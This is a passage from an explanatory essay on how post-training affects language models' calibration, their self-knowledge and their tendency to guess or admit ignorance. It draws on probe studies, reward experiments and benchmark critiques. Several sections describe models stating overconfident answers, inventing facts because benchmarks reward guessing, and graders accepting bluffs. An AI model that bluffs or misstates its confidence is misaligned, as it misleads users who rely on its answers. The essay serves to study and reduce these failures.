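| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
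| GPT-4, science exam | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.820 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.462 | 0.622 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, science exam | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.707 | 0.648 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.407 | 0.502 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in every row, but it did not always rank the answers better. On trivia and science questions, GPT-4's ranking hardly changed and Llama's got worse, so asking the models for their confidence mainly reduced overconfidence. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence ranked the answers better for both models. A model can repeat the same misconception ten times, and Huang and colleagues also found that agreement between samples was a poor sign of accuracy after post-training.

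Asking for several possible answers before the probabilities improved calibration further. ChatGPT's ECE on the science questions fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four. Its ranking score rose only from 0.744 to 0.763, so considering alternatives again improved the scale of its stated confidence more than its ability to identify errors. Step-by-step reasoning did not improve stated confidence.

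These results fit Christiano's view that a chat model can report a belief that its choice of answer does not express. They are also compatible with the finding that chat models are often worse calibrated than base models in both token probabilities and stated confidence. Suppose post-training raises the ECE of token probabilities from 0.05 to 0.25 and the ECE of stated confidence from 0.10 to 0.15. Stated confidence is then better calibrated than token probabilities in the chat model, even though training made both worse. Tian and colleagues mainly compared the two measures within chat models. When they compared Llama 2 70B before and after RLHF, its token probabilities generally got worse on both ECE and ranking.

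Christiano's forecast was partly right. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, the confidence that models stated as written percentages was far worse calibrated than the base models' token probabilities. But the chat models' written percentages were also worse calibrated than the base models' written percentages, largely because the chat models gave their own answers higher ones.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

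The gap between what a model can report and what it does also appears in tasks that involve chance. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 separate attempts. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction had affected the output. When they asked for the whole distribution in one reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

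They measured errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

Averaged over five tasks, GPT-4o's distance from the target distribution was 0.52 when it produced one answer at a time and 0.03 when it described the distribution. For scale, always answering A when the target is 70% A gives a distance of 0.3. None of seven changes to the prompt brought the distance for one-at-a-time answers below 0.43.

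Raising the temperature could not fix this either. On some tasks, the top two logits differed by more than 14. Restoring odds of 70 to 30, which correspond to a difference of 0.85, would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's maximum is 2.

The prompts in these tasks contained the target percentages, so GPT-4o only had to repeat them. Jang and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the model had to estimate how people had answered 100 questions from American opinion surveys. Its direct estimates had an average distance of 0.22 from the real results. When it answered as 100 imaginary people, one at a time, the pooled answers had a distance of 0.46. Even on the 25 questions where the direct estimates were least accurate, they were closer than the pooled answers, at 0.339 against 0.494. When the model answered the same question 50 times as the same imaginary person, it gave the same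 answer every time in 57% of cases.

The researchers then compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five sampling tasks:

| Family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Mistral's developers describe its tuning as SFT without RLHF, so this failure can occur without RLHF. In OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute, the distance rose at each stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. More training alone did not have this effect. A coding version of the Qwen2.5 base model, trained on trillions of additional tokens without instruction tuning, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the original's 0.203.

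Jang and colleagues varied the amount of tuning by adding different proportions of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 at 0% to 0.459 at 100% and 0.519 at 125%. The prompt stayed the same, so the change in weights caused the change in sampling.

The study supports Christiano's distinction, but it also shows a limit to his explanation. Always giving the likelier answer helps when someone asks a factual question, but the tuned models did much the same when asked for a random draw, where it is unhelpful. Some of the concentration therefore looks like a general effect of training.

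Jang and colleagues write that the knowledge "survives", but they tested descriptions only in tuned models, not in the base models, so it is unclear whether tuning made the descriptions better or worse. Estimating how other people answer a survey is also a different skill from estimating whether one's own answer is right.

### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the network

Researchers can bypass the output by training a probe, a simple model that predicts something from the network's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, and the sum measures how far the activations lie along it.

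Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes to compare accuracy with stated confidence. They sampled 50 answers to each question, calculated the share that were right, and trained a probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, with a prompt that did not mention confidence, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions. A second probe explained up to 85% of the variation in the confidence the model stated when asked.

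The two directions were nearly unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains information about its likely accuracy but does not use it when stating confidence.

This geometry is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional activation space usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Perpendicular directions can also carry the same information. For example, if two activations always have equal values, a probe that reads only the first is perpendicular to a probe that reads only the second, but both give the same result. Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions and found angles close to those of random groups, but this comparison has the same limitation.

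Their calibration results are stronger. They compared activations on the same question under prompts that led to high and low confidence, and found another direction that controls stated confidence. Adding this direction to the activations raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. They then adjusted the activations separately for each question so that the model's stated confidence would roughly match the accuracy probe's prediction. On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B. They had trained the probe on questions with known answers, so the experiment shows that the activations contained useful information, but not that the model could have reported it unaided.

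Miao and Ungar found that the relationship between confidence and accuracy reversed when one prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution. Using directions computed from the difference between group averages, they found a cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions of up to +0.26 when they asked only for confidence, and as low as −0.63 when they asked for both. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they say they read the activations before the model had written anything, so working through the solution cannot have caused it.

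The geometric comparisons above come from the base version of Qwen2.5, and the calibration results also appear to come from base models. The main experiment on chat models applied the direction that controls stated confidence in each base model to the corresponding chat model. Subtracting this direction lowered average stated confidence from 88% to 39% for Qwen, from 88% to 11% for Llama and from 63% to 38% for Mistral, so it still controls stated confidence at least partly after post-training. The experiment did not test whether the accuracy signal also survived, so it does not show that the chat models still contain information about when they are likely to be wrong.

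*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) provides some evidence that activations in some post-trained models contain information about accuracy beyond the usual confidence measure, the model's top token probability. Adding information from activations to this probability raised the AUROC from 0.650 to 0.829 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.743 to 0.769 for the smaller SmolLM3. The gain was less than 0.005 for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B.

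### Truth is easier to read after post-training

Other probes test whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, averaged the activations for true statements and subtracted the average for false ones. The resulting "truthfulness direction" was very similar in the base, SFT and final chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When applied to the chat model's activations, a probe trained on the base model correctly classified 81% to 99% of statements, depending on the topic. Its accuracy on every topic was within four percentage points of that of a probe trained on the chat model itself.

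Adding or subtracting the base model's direction could also switch the chat model's verdict between "true" and "false" about as effectively as using the chat model's own direction.

Du and colleagues looked to "entropy neurons" to explain the change in confidence. Much like the temperature setting, these neurons make predictions more or less concentrated without changing which token ranks first. But the base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, and the researchers left the change unexplained.

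Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that truth became easier to read after post-training. Their statements came in pairs that differed only in the answer. For instance, one said that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and its false twin said the Marine Corps. They trained probes on OLMo 3 before and after post-training, using different numbers of labelled statements. These are the AUROCs:

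| Model and labelled statements | Base model | Post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, one thousand | 0.79 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| 7B, one million | 0.889 | about 0.904 |
| 32B, one thousand | 0.85 | 0.89 to 0.90 |
| 32B, one million | 0.928 | about 0.938 |

With a million labels, the SFT, DPO and final versions were within 0.002 of one another, so nearly all the gain was present after SFT and the later stages did not undo it. The probes also made fewer ranking errors on the post-trained version of Qwen2.5 at all seven model sizes.

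The larger gains with few labels suggest that post-training made the model's internal distinction between true and false statements more accessible to a simple probe, without necessarily teaching the model more facts. The format may also have helped, because Wu and Wei presented each statement as a user's message, a format that post-trained models have had more training on. Even so, the result is clear evidence against the idea that post-training generally erases this distinction.

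However, judging supplied statements differs from judging one's own answers. The researchers created the false statements by substituting wrong answers. A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to detect, because they are the wrong answers to which it gave a higher probability than the right one. A chat model could therefore be good at spotting false statements supplied to it and still have no useful signal that its own answers are wrong.

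### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information related to the right answer, but not that the model uses it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) use a simple example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* to explain that a successful probe also does not show that the information is missing from the output probabilities.

Suppose the correct answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model always gives answer 0 a logit of 0, and gives answer 1 a logit of −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. It therefore always chooses 0, but its probabilities reveal when this is a mistake, because answer 1 gets about 27% when it is right and 12% when it is wrong. A probe that identifies every mistake might appear to have found hidden knowledge, even though the same information is already in the model's output probabilities.

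Each step towards the output can lose information about the correct answer but cannot add any. An ideal reader could therefore learn at least as much from the final activations as from the logits, and at least as much from the logits as from the chosen answer alone. Comparing a probe of the activations with the chosen answer doesn't show which of these two steps lost the information. To test whether information is lost before the logits, researchers have to compare a probe of the activations with a similar probe of the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for late-stage errors in a small base model and found no clear advantage for the activations. The model's task was to recall pairings listed in the prompt, so the result may not apply to factual knowledge.

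A probe can also succeed by detecting how hard a task is in general, rather than the model's knowledge of its own abilities. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, presumably because longer tasks tend to be harder. The probe clearly had more information than prompt length, but it could still have relied partly on other signs of general difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues raised the same concern about P(IK).

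A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because training can move information to a different direction without removing it. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The accuracy of a probe trained once on the base model fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, but the accuracy of probes retrained at each step fell only to 79.2%. The first measurement therefore overstated the decline, and even the smaller drop could mean that the information had become harder for a linear probe to read. In their tests of OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy instead rose from 78.7% to 95.3% at supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off.

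### What would count as a real loss?

A rise in ECE does not by itself show that a model has lost self-knowledge, because rescaling may repair it if the model's confidence still ranks its answers as well as before. A fall in AUROC is stronger evidence, but it can also happen without any loss of self-knowledge.

Suppose a model gets ten questions right at 90% confidence, five wrong at 90% and five wrong at 30%. Its AUROC is 0.75. Training then teaches it the answers to the five questions it had answered at 30%, and it now gives those answers at 90%. The model has fifteen right answers and five wrong ones, all at 90%, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. It has lost no information about the five remaining mistakes, because it also gave those answers at 90% before training. To avoid this problem, researchers could compare the model before and after training on questions where its answer stayed the same.

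Evidence of loss would be convincing if every measure of self-knowledge got worse on such questions. Token probabilities and stated confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones less well, the model's choice of when to abstain would become less informative, and newly trained probes would be worse at predicting whether the model's answers were right. If the probes did as well as before while the other measures got worse, the problem would be in what the model reports.

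None of these studies measured all the channels before and after RLHF. Leng and colleagues found that stated confidence became almost no better than chance when PPO used a biased reward model, but stated confidence is only one channel. Huang and colleagues' DPO experiments come closer. Their probes examined the model's own answers and worked about as well after DPO as on the base model, while the warnings in the chat model's outputs were much weaker. For that 7-billion-parameter model, at least, the evidence suggests that the self-knowledge is missing from what the model says rather than lost, though someone using a chat window still cannot see what the probe detects.

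## Does post-training teach a model to admit ignorance or to guess?

A model that contains usable information about its own errors could learn to say "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. Whether post-training teaches this depends on how the training examples and rewards handle questions the model cannot answer.

### How true answers can teach a model to invent

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and lead author of the paper that introduced PPO, argued that training by imitation causes much of the guessing and that reinforcement learning can fix it. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he compared a base model's knowledge to a graph of connected facts and said that fine-tuning teaches the model how to use the graph to answer questions.

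Suppose a model is trained to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for the genre of *Star Wars*. The base model already has this fact, so the example teaches it to state what it knows. Suppose it is also trained to answer "Solo" when asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the base model never saw that title, the example teaches it to make up answers to such questions, even though "Solo" is correct. Bad examples can also teach a model to withhold facts that it has.

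The SFT loss trains the model to copy how often the contractors admitted ignorance, which depends on what they knew or could look up. Suppose the training data includes 1,000 questions that the model cannot answer, and the contractors looked up all the answers. "I don't know" never appears as a reply, so the model lowers its loss by making that reply very improbable, even if its activations clearly mark these questions as unfamiliar. If the contractors had instead written "I don't know" for a random 300 of these questions, the model would learn to say it about 30% of the time.

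Contractors cannot easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Schulman saw the same problem when a larger model writes the examples. Alpaca, for instance, is a small model trained on the output of a larger OpenAI model. He predicted that small models trained this way would hallucinate more, because they learn to answer like the larger model without having its knowledge.

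In his remedy, SFT examples can show the model how to express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. Reinforcement learning can then teach it when to do so, because the reward depends on whether the model's own answer was right. On this view, RLHF should make a model better at reporting its own limits.

The evidence from earlier models is mixed. SFT on general examples doubled the error rate among Tülu 3's confident answers, as we would expect from Schulman's argument. But InstructGPT hallucinated more often than the SFT models, although the SFT models' short answers may explain some of the difference. Evidently, not every reward used in reinforcement learning teaches a model what it does not know.

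### When the writer knows more than the model

The Han Solo example is one case of a wider problem with imitation. People act on information that the training text does not contain. Suppose a delivery company trains a model on chats between customers and support staff. The staff could see a tracking screen, so they wrote replies such as "Your parcel will arrive on Thursday". The model has only the chat text. If parcels arrive equally often on each of five weekdays, it minimises its loss by giving each day a probability of 20%. It then names a day as plainly as the staff did, and is right one time in five.

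If $h$ stands for the hidden information, here the delivery day on the screen, the model learns to predict

$$P(\text{reply}\mid\text{chat})=\sum_h P(\text{reply}\mid\text{chat},h)\,P(h\mid\text{chat})$$

When the model samples a reply from this distribution, it in effect guesses what the screen shows and writes as if it had read it. A person who couldn't see the screen would ask for the tracking number or offer to check, but the model rarely does either, because the staff whose replies it learned from could see it and rarely needed to.

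In this example the token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since each day gets 20% and is right 20% of the time, but the wording is overconfident. Imitation can therefore teach a model to mislead people with its wording even when its token probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty. A test based only on token probabilities would miss this problem.

A model can also know more than the people it imitates, in which case it will ask unnecessary questions and give worse answers than it could. This is usually less dangerous, though it may lead developers to underestimate the model. A difference in skill has similar effects to a difference in information. A model that imitates someone good at mental arithmetic will seldom use a calculator, even if it makes far more mistakes than that person.

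Developers could try to put everything the writer knew into the prompt, but they would get no warning if they left something out, because the model would guess the missing information. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch between the writer's knowledge and the model's because the model is rewarded for acting on its own information. If the penalty for naming the wrong day is large enough, asking for the tracking number becomes the better choice. This only works if the reward is accurate. The usual drift penalty may also slow the correction, because it discourages any departure from the SFT model's replies, including the overconfident ones.

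### Changing the labels on unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how unfamiliar examples affect the base model Llama 2 7B by changing the examples' labels and keeping the rest of the training the same. To measure how unfamiliar a trivia question was, they gave the base model a few solved examples, sampled 12 answers to the question and counted the wrong ones. For MMLU, they used the negative logarithm of the base model's probability for the correct letter.

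They propose that, on unfamiliar questions, a fine-tuned model falls back on a "blind guess", the response that would have done best on the unfamiliar training examples if the model could not tell them apart:

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_P\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

Here $P$ is a single distribution over responses, $s_i$ is the label or reward function for training example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. For SFT, the best blind guess gives each response a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples.

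The MMLU experiment compared two fine-tuned models. Both were trained on familiar questions with labels spread evenly over A, B, C and D. On unfamiliar questions, the first model's training labels were also spread evenly, but the second model's were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C.

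The trivia experiment compared three ways of labelling the training questions:

| Training labels | Response as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to all questions | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | No change in how often it said "I don't know" |

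The model with random labels was trained on "I don't know" as often as the model with matched labels, so exposure to the phrase was not enough to teach a model when to use it. The labels must match the gaps in that model's own knowledge. Developers who just add some humble answers written by people are doing something closer to random labeling, which may produce misplaced doubt like InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin.

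Matched labels have a drawback too, because the developer has to choose a cut-off. If the base model answers a question correctly in 4 of 12 attempts and the developer labels it "I don't know", the trained model declines a question it would have answered correctly a third of the time. This problem appeared in *Alignment for Honesty*, a 2024 paper in which Yang, Chern and colleagues trained Llama 2 chat models to decline questions they could not answer. The models also began to refuse some questions they had previously answered correctly. Another drawback is that the labels suit only one base model, so a more knowledgeable successor would need new ones.

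### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning does not need a label for each gap in the model's knowledge, but it does need a reward for abstaining. Let $R$ be the reward for a right answer, $W$ for a wrong answer and $A$ for abstaining. If the model has a chance $q$ of being right, answering earns more on average when $qR+(1-q)W>A$, which rearranges to

$$q>\frac{A-W}{R-W}$$

Kang and colleagues trained models with PPO using two sets of rewards. Both gave 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. In the first set, abstaining also earned −3, so the threshold for answering was zero and a guess could never score worse than abstaining. In the second, abstaining earned 0, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right was above a threshold of 60%. A random guess on a four-option question has an expected reward of $0.25\times2-0.75\times3=-1.75$, which is better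 than abstaining under the first set and worse under the second.

The results matched the arithmetic. On familiar questions, models trained with either set of rewards favoured the right answer. As questions became less familiar, models that lost 3 for abstaining guessed more, and models that lost nothing abstained more. This happened on both MMLU and trivia questions. So PPO can teach a model either to guess or to admit ignorance, depending on the reward. However, these rewards came from known answers, whereas RLHF uses rewards learned from people's comparisons.

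Schulman thought that comparisons were a weak signal for this purpose, because they show which answer is better but not by how much. Suppose raters always prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. A reward model could score the three at 1, 0.9 and 0, or at 1, 0.1 and 0, and agree with every comparison either way. But the formula gives a threshold of 90% in the first case and 10% in the second. If the reward model scores "I don't know" below a confident wrong answer, as the bias against hedging suggests some would, the language model gets the most reward by never abstaining.

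Long answers make the problem harder. According to The Decoder, Schulman observed that ChatGPT's answers are rarely completely wrong and usually mix true and false claims, or contain one error in 100 lines of code. Some statements are misleading without being false. Raters may also lack the information to check a claim, so RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". Schulman hoped that other AI models could help check claims, and that models would guess less if they retrieved and cited sources.

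### When the reward model has to guess too

A reward model is a fine-tuned language model, so it can also be given claims it lacks the knowledge to judge. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Half of the familiar training examples had correct answers, but the unfamiliar ones were all correct for one model and all incorrect for the other. As the test material became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted towards 1 and the second's towards 0.

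The researchers then examined how this affects models that write biographies and plot summaries. They used FActScore, a program that splits a text into separate claims and checks them against retrieved documents. An answer earned 2 points for each true claim and lost 3 for each false one, so adding a claim raised the expected score only if the claim was more than 60% likely to be true. FActScore was too slow to use throughout PPO, so the researchers used it to label training data for two reward models, both built from Llama 2 7B.

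One reward model learned from texts by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. These contained many true facts that Llama 2 did not have, and the labels correctly gave them high scores. The reward model could not verify these facts, so it learned that unfamiliar details tend to deserve a high score, which is the Han Solo problem again. The other reward model learned from Llama 2's own texts. When Llama 2 wrote about subjects it knew little about, most of the details were false, so this reward model learned from the labels to give unfamiliar details a low score.

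The table gives the average share of claims that were true after each kind of training:

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts | 53% | 54% |
| PPO, reward model trained on Llama 2's texts | 64% | 80% |

The PPO model trained with the second reward model made at least as many true claims as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, so the improvement did not come just from shorter answers. For *The Whales of August*, the SFT model set the film in the fictional town of Eastport and named both of its elderly sisters. The PPO model wrote only that the film was about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. For *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog owned by a boy named Jimmy. The PPO model correctly mentioned puppets but wrongly called the show a series of short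 films.

These results are good evidence for Schulman's view that reinforcement learning can teach a model to stay within its knowledge, even in longer answers. They also show that accurate labels are not enough if the reward model cannot determine why they are accurate. The experiments used one small base model, narrow tasks, and test questions similar to the training questions. Kang and colleagues say that their account covers completely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones, which are common in ordinary use.

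Classic RLHF resembles the better arrangement in that OpenAI's contractors ranked answers written by the SFT model itself. But the labels for Llama 2's texts were useful because FActScore detected most of the invented details. A rater who cannot check an obscure biography may reward such details, and the reward model would then learn to favour them. Preference datasets that contain answers from stronger models carry the same risk as the GPT-3.5 texts, even when the raters make no mistakes.

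### Why most tests favour guessing

Developers also shape their models by choosing which test scores to improve. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these tests reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in the autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

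Even a calibrated base model makes errors of this kind, but post-training could remove them. The researchers point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be of limited use. They want to explain why real chat models, which are much less restricted, so often guess.

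Their explanation is that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This sets $R = 1$ and $W = A = 0$ in the formula for the abstention threshold, so the threshold is zero. A randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

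The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine mark answers strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but under its rubric "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. Several of the other benchmarks also use a language model to mark answers, and it may sometimes accept a bluff as correct, which rewards guessing even more.

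Kang and colleagues' models learned to guess when they received 2 for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. These rewards are equivalent to this scheme's 1, 0 and 0, because multiplying by five and subtracting three does not change which choice is best. Training a model directly on this scheme can therefore teach it to guess. RLVR often uses the same scheme, so it too gives a model no reason to abstain.

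Kalai and colleagues prove that this marking never makes abstention the best choice, but they do not measure how much it changes real models. Developers use benchmarks to compare training methods and advertise their models, so it is reasonable to expect some effect. Its size may vary between companies, because developers can also use private tests that penalise errors. The argument applies to any training that aims at such scores, whether or not it uses human preferences. Kalai and colleagues also credit RLHF with reducing some false statements that a base model picks up from its training text, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

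Web search reduces a model's need to guess but does not remove the incentive to guess. When the search fails, a guess still has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

### Making wrong answers cost something

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and state it in the question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a chance $q$ of being right then has an expected score of

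$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when $q(1-t)>(1-q)t$, which simplifies to $q>t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses $0.75/0.25=3$ points. (The paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure would average $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points by answering, so it should answer. At 70%, it would average $0.7-0.3\times3=-0.2$, so it should abstain.

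Consider a calibrated model that takes a test of 100 questions. It is 90% sure of its answers to 60 of them and 20% sure of its answers to the other 40. If it answers everything, it gets 62 right and 38 wrong. If it answers only the first 60, it gets 54 right and 6 wrong. The threshold determines which strategy scores better:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Score if it answers everything | Score if it answers only the first 60 |
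|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 62 | 54 |
| 50% | 1 | 24 | 48 |
| 75% | 3 | −52 | 36 |
| 90% | 9 | −280 | 0 |

This marking also rewards a model for distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it cannot. Suppose another model also gets 62 of the 100 right but assigns 62% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 75% its best strategy is to abstain on every question and score 0, while the first model can score 36. Penalties for wrong answers therefore cannot make up for a lack of information about which answers are doubtful, but they give developers a reason to train models to use whatever information the models have.

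Some exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the SAT. Students know the rule before they start, and Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to give it to models too. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains will do better under a harsh penalty and one that often guesses under a mild penalty, so no single model is best in general. When the instructions state the confidence threshold for answering, one model can adapt to every penalty.

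Testers can then ask the same questions at several confidence thresholds and see whether the model adjusts. A model that answers as many questions at 90% as at 50%, and is right equally often, is ignoring either the instruction or its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues call the ability to adjust correctly "behavioral calibration". The test measures abstention directly, so it does not require token probabilities or a stated confidence percentage.

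Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose a milder change. Leaderboards would add a calibration column beside the main score, and reviewers would treat a missing calibration figure as a gap in a paper. Adding a column would be easier for existing benchmarks and would help people choose between models, but guessing would still raise the main score. Kalai and colleagues fear that separate measures of honesty have little influence when most prominent scores penalise abstention, so they want to change the main scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the two proposals compatible.

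A single threshold is still a crude measure of what users want, because it applies the same penalty to a wrong film title as to a wrong drug dose. A model can also avoid a false claim without saying "I don't know". It could say that Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. Right-or-wrong marking would probably give no credit for any of these, even when one of them is the most useful reply.

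### How often current models guess

Recent figures suggest that models with better factual recall are not always more willing to abstain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5. On factual questions that the models had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net accuracy score was below Mythos 5's by less than the margin of error, and above those of all other Claude models.

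If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, Mythos 5.1 added about as many wrong answers as right ones. That is roughly neutral at a threshold of 50%, where a wrong answer loses 1 point. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so each extra pair of one right and one wrong answer would lower the score by 2. Whether the change is an improvement therefore depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person asking.

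Results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, show a similar tension. *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on accuracy and on the test's overall index, which balances recalling facts against inventing them. But it ranked only 15th on the "non-hallucination rate", which reflects how often a model admits ignorance or refuses instead of answering wrongly.

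A model can lead on accuracy and the overall index despite a poor non-hallucination rate. Suppose one model gets 60 questions right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10, while another gets 30 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 50. Of the questions it doesn't get right, the first model answers 75% wrongly, compared with 29% for the second. Yet the first model's right answers outnumber its wrong ones by 30, compared with 10 for the second, because it knows much more. The non-hallucination rate is therefore a better measure of how a model handles gaps in its knowledge, and the overall index is a better measure of how useful its answers are.

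At least one prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, now includes a test that takes invented answers into account. The company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that test, AA-Omniscience, among the nine in the index. This is a step towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, though a model that tends to guess can still get a high overall score.

The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra. The drop could come from more knowledge, more checking or more abstention, and only more abstention would show that the model admits ignorance more readily. The figure also isn't directly comparable with the AA-Omniscience rate, because hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions and the denominator.

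These figures reflect the whole training process, including the base model's knowledge, SFT, every kind of reinforcement learning and any instructions added afterwards, so they cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. When Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5, the cause could be a change in human preference data, a reward that favours correct answers, or a base model with different knowledge.

Factual quizzes also miss forms of overconfidence that matter in research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. The model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work. A model that said "I don't know" more often on trivia questions might still misjudge how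 much an idea adds to existing work.

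## Can training reward accurate confidence without making answers worse?

A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model when to abstain, but users still cannot tell whether an answer it gives is 76% or 99% likely to be right. To teach models to express that difference, several teams have put a proper scoring rule into the reward.

### One reward for the answer and its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

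$$R = z-(q-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. With 60% confidence, the same answer earns 0.84 or −0.36.

Suppose the answer has a chance $p$ of being right. The expected reward is

$$p\big(1-(1-q)^2\big)-(1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq-q^2 \;=\; p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q=p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward for an answer by stating the probability it assigns to that answer. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the most likely answer still earns the most. If a model assigns 80% probability to A and 20% to B, its expected reward is 0.64 for answering A with 80% confidence and 0.04 for answering B with 20% confidence. Answering A with 100% confidence lowers the expected reward to 0.60.

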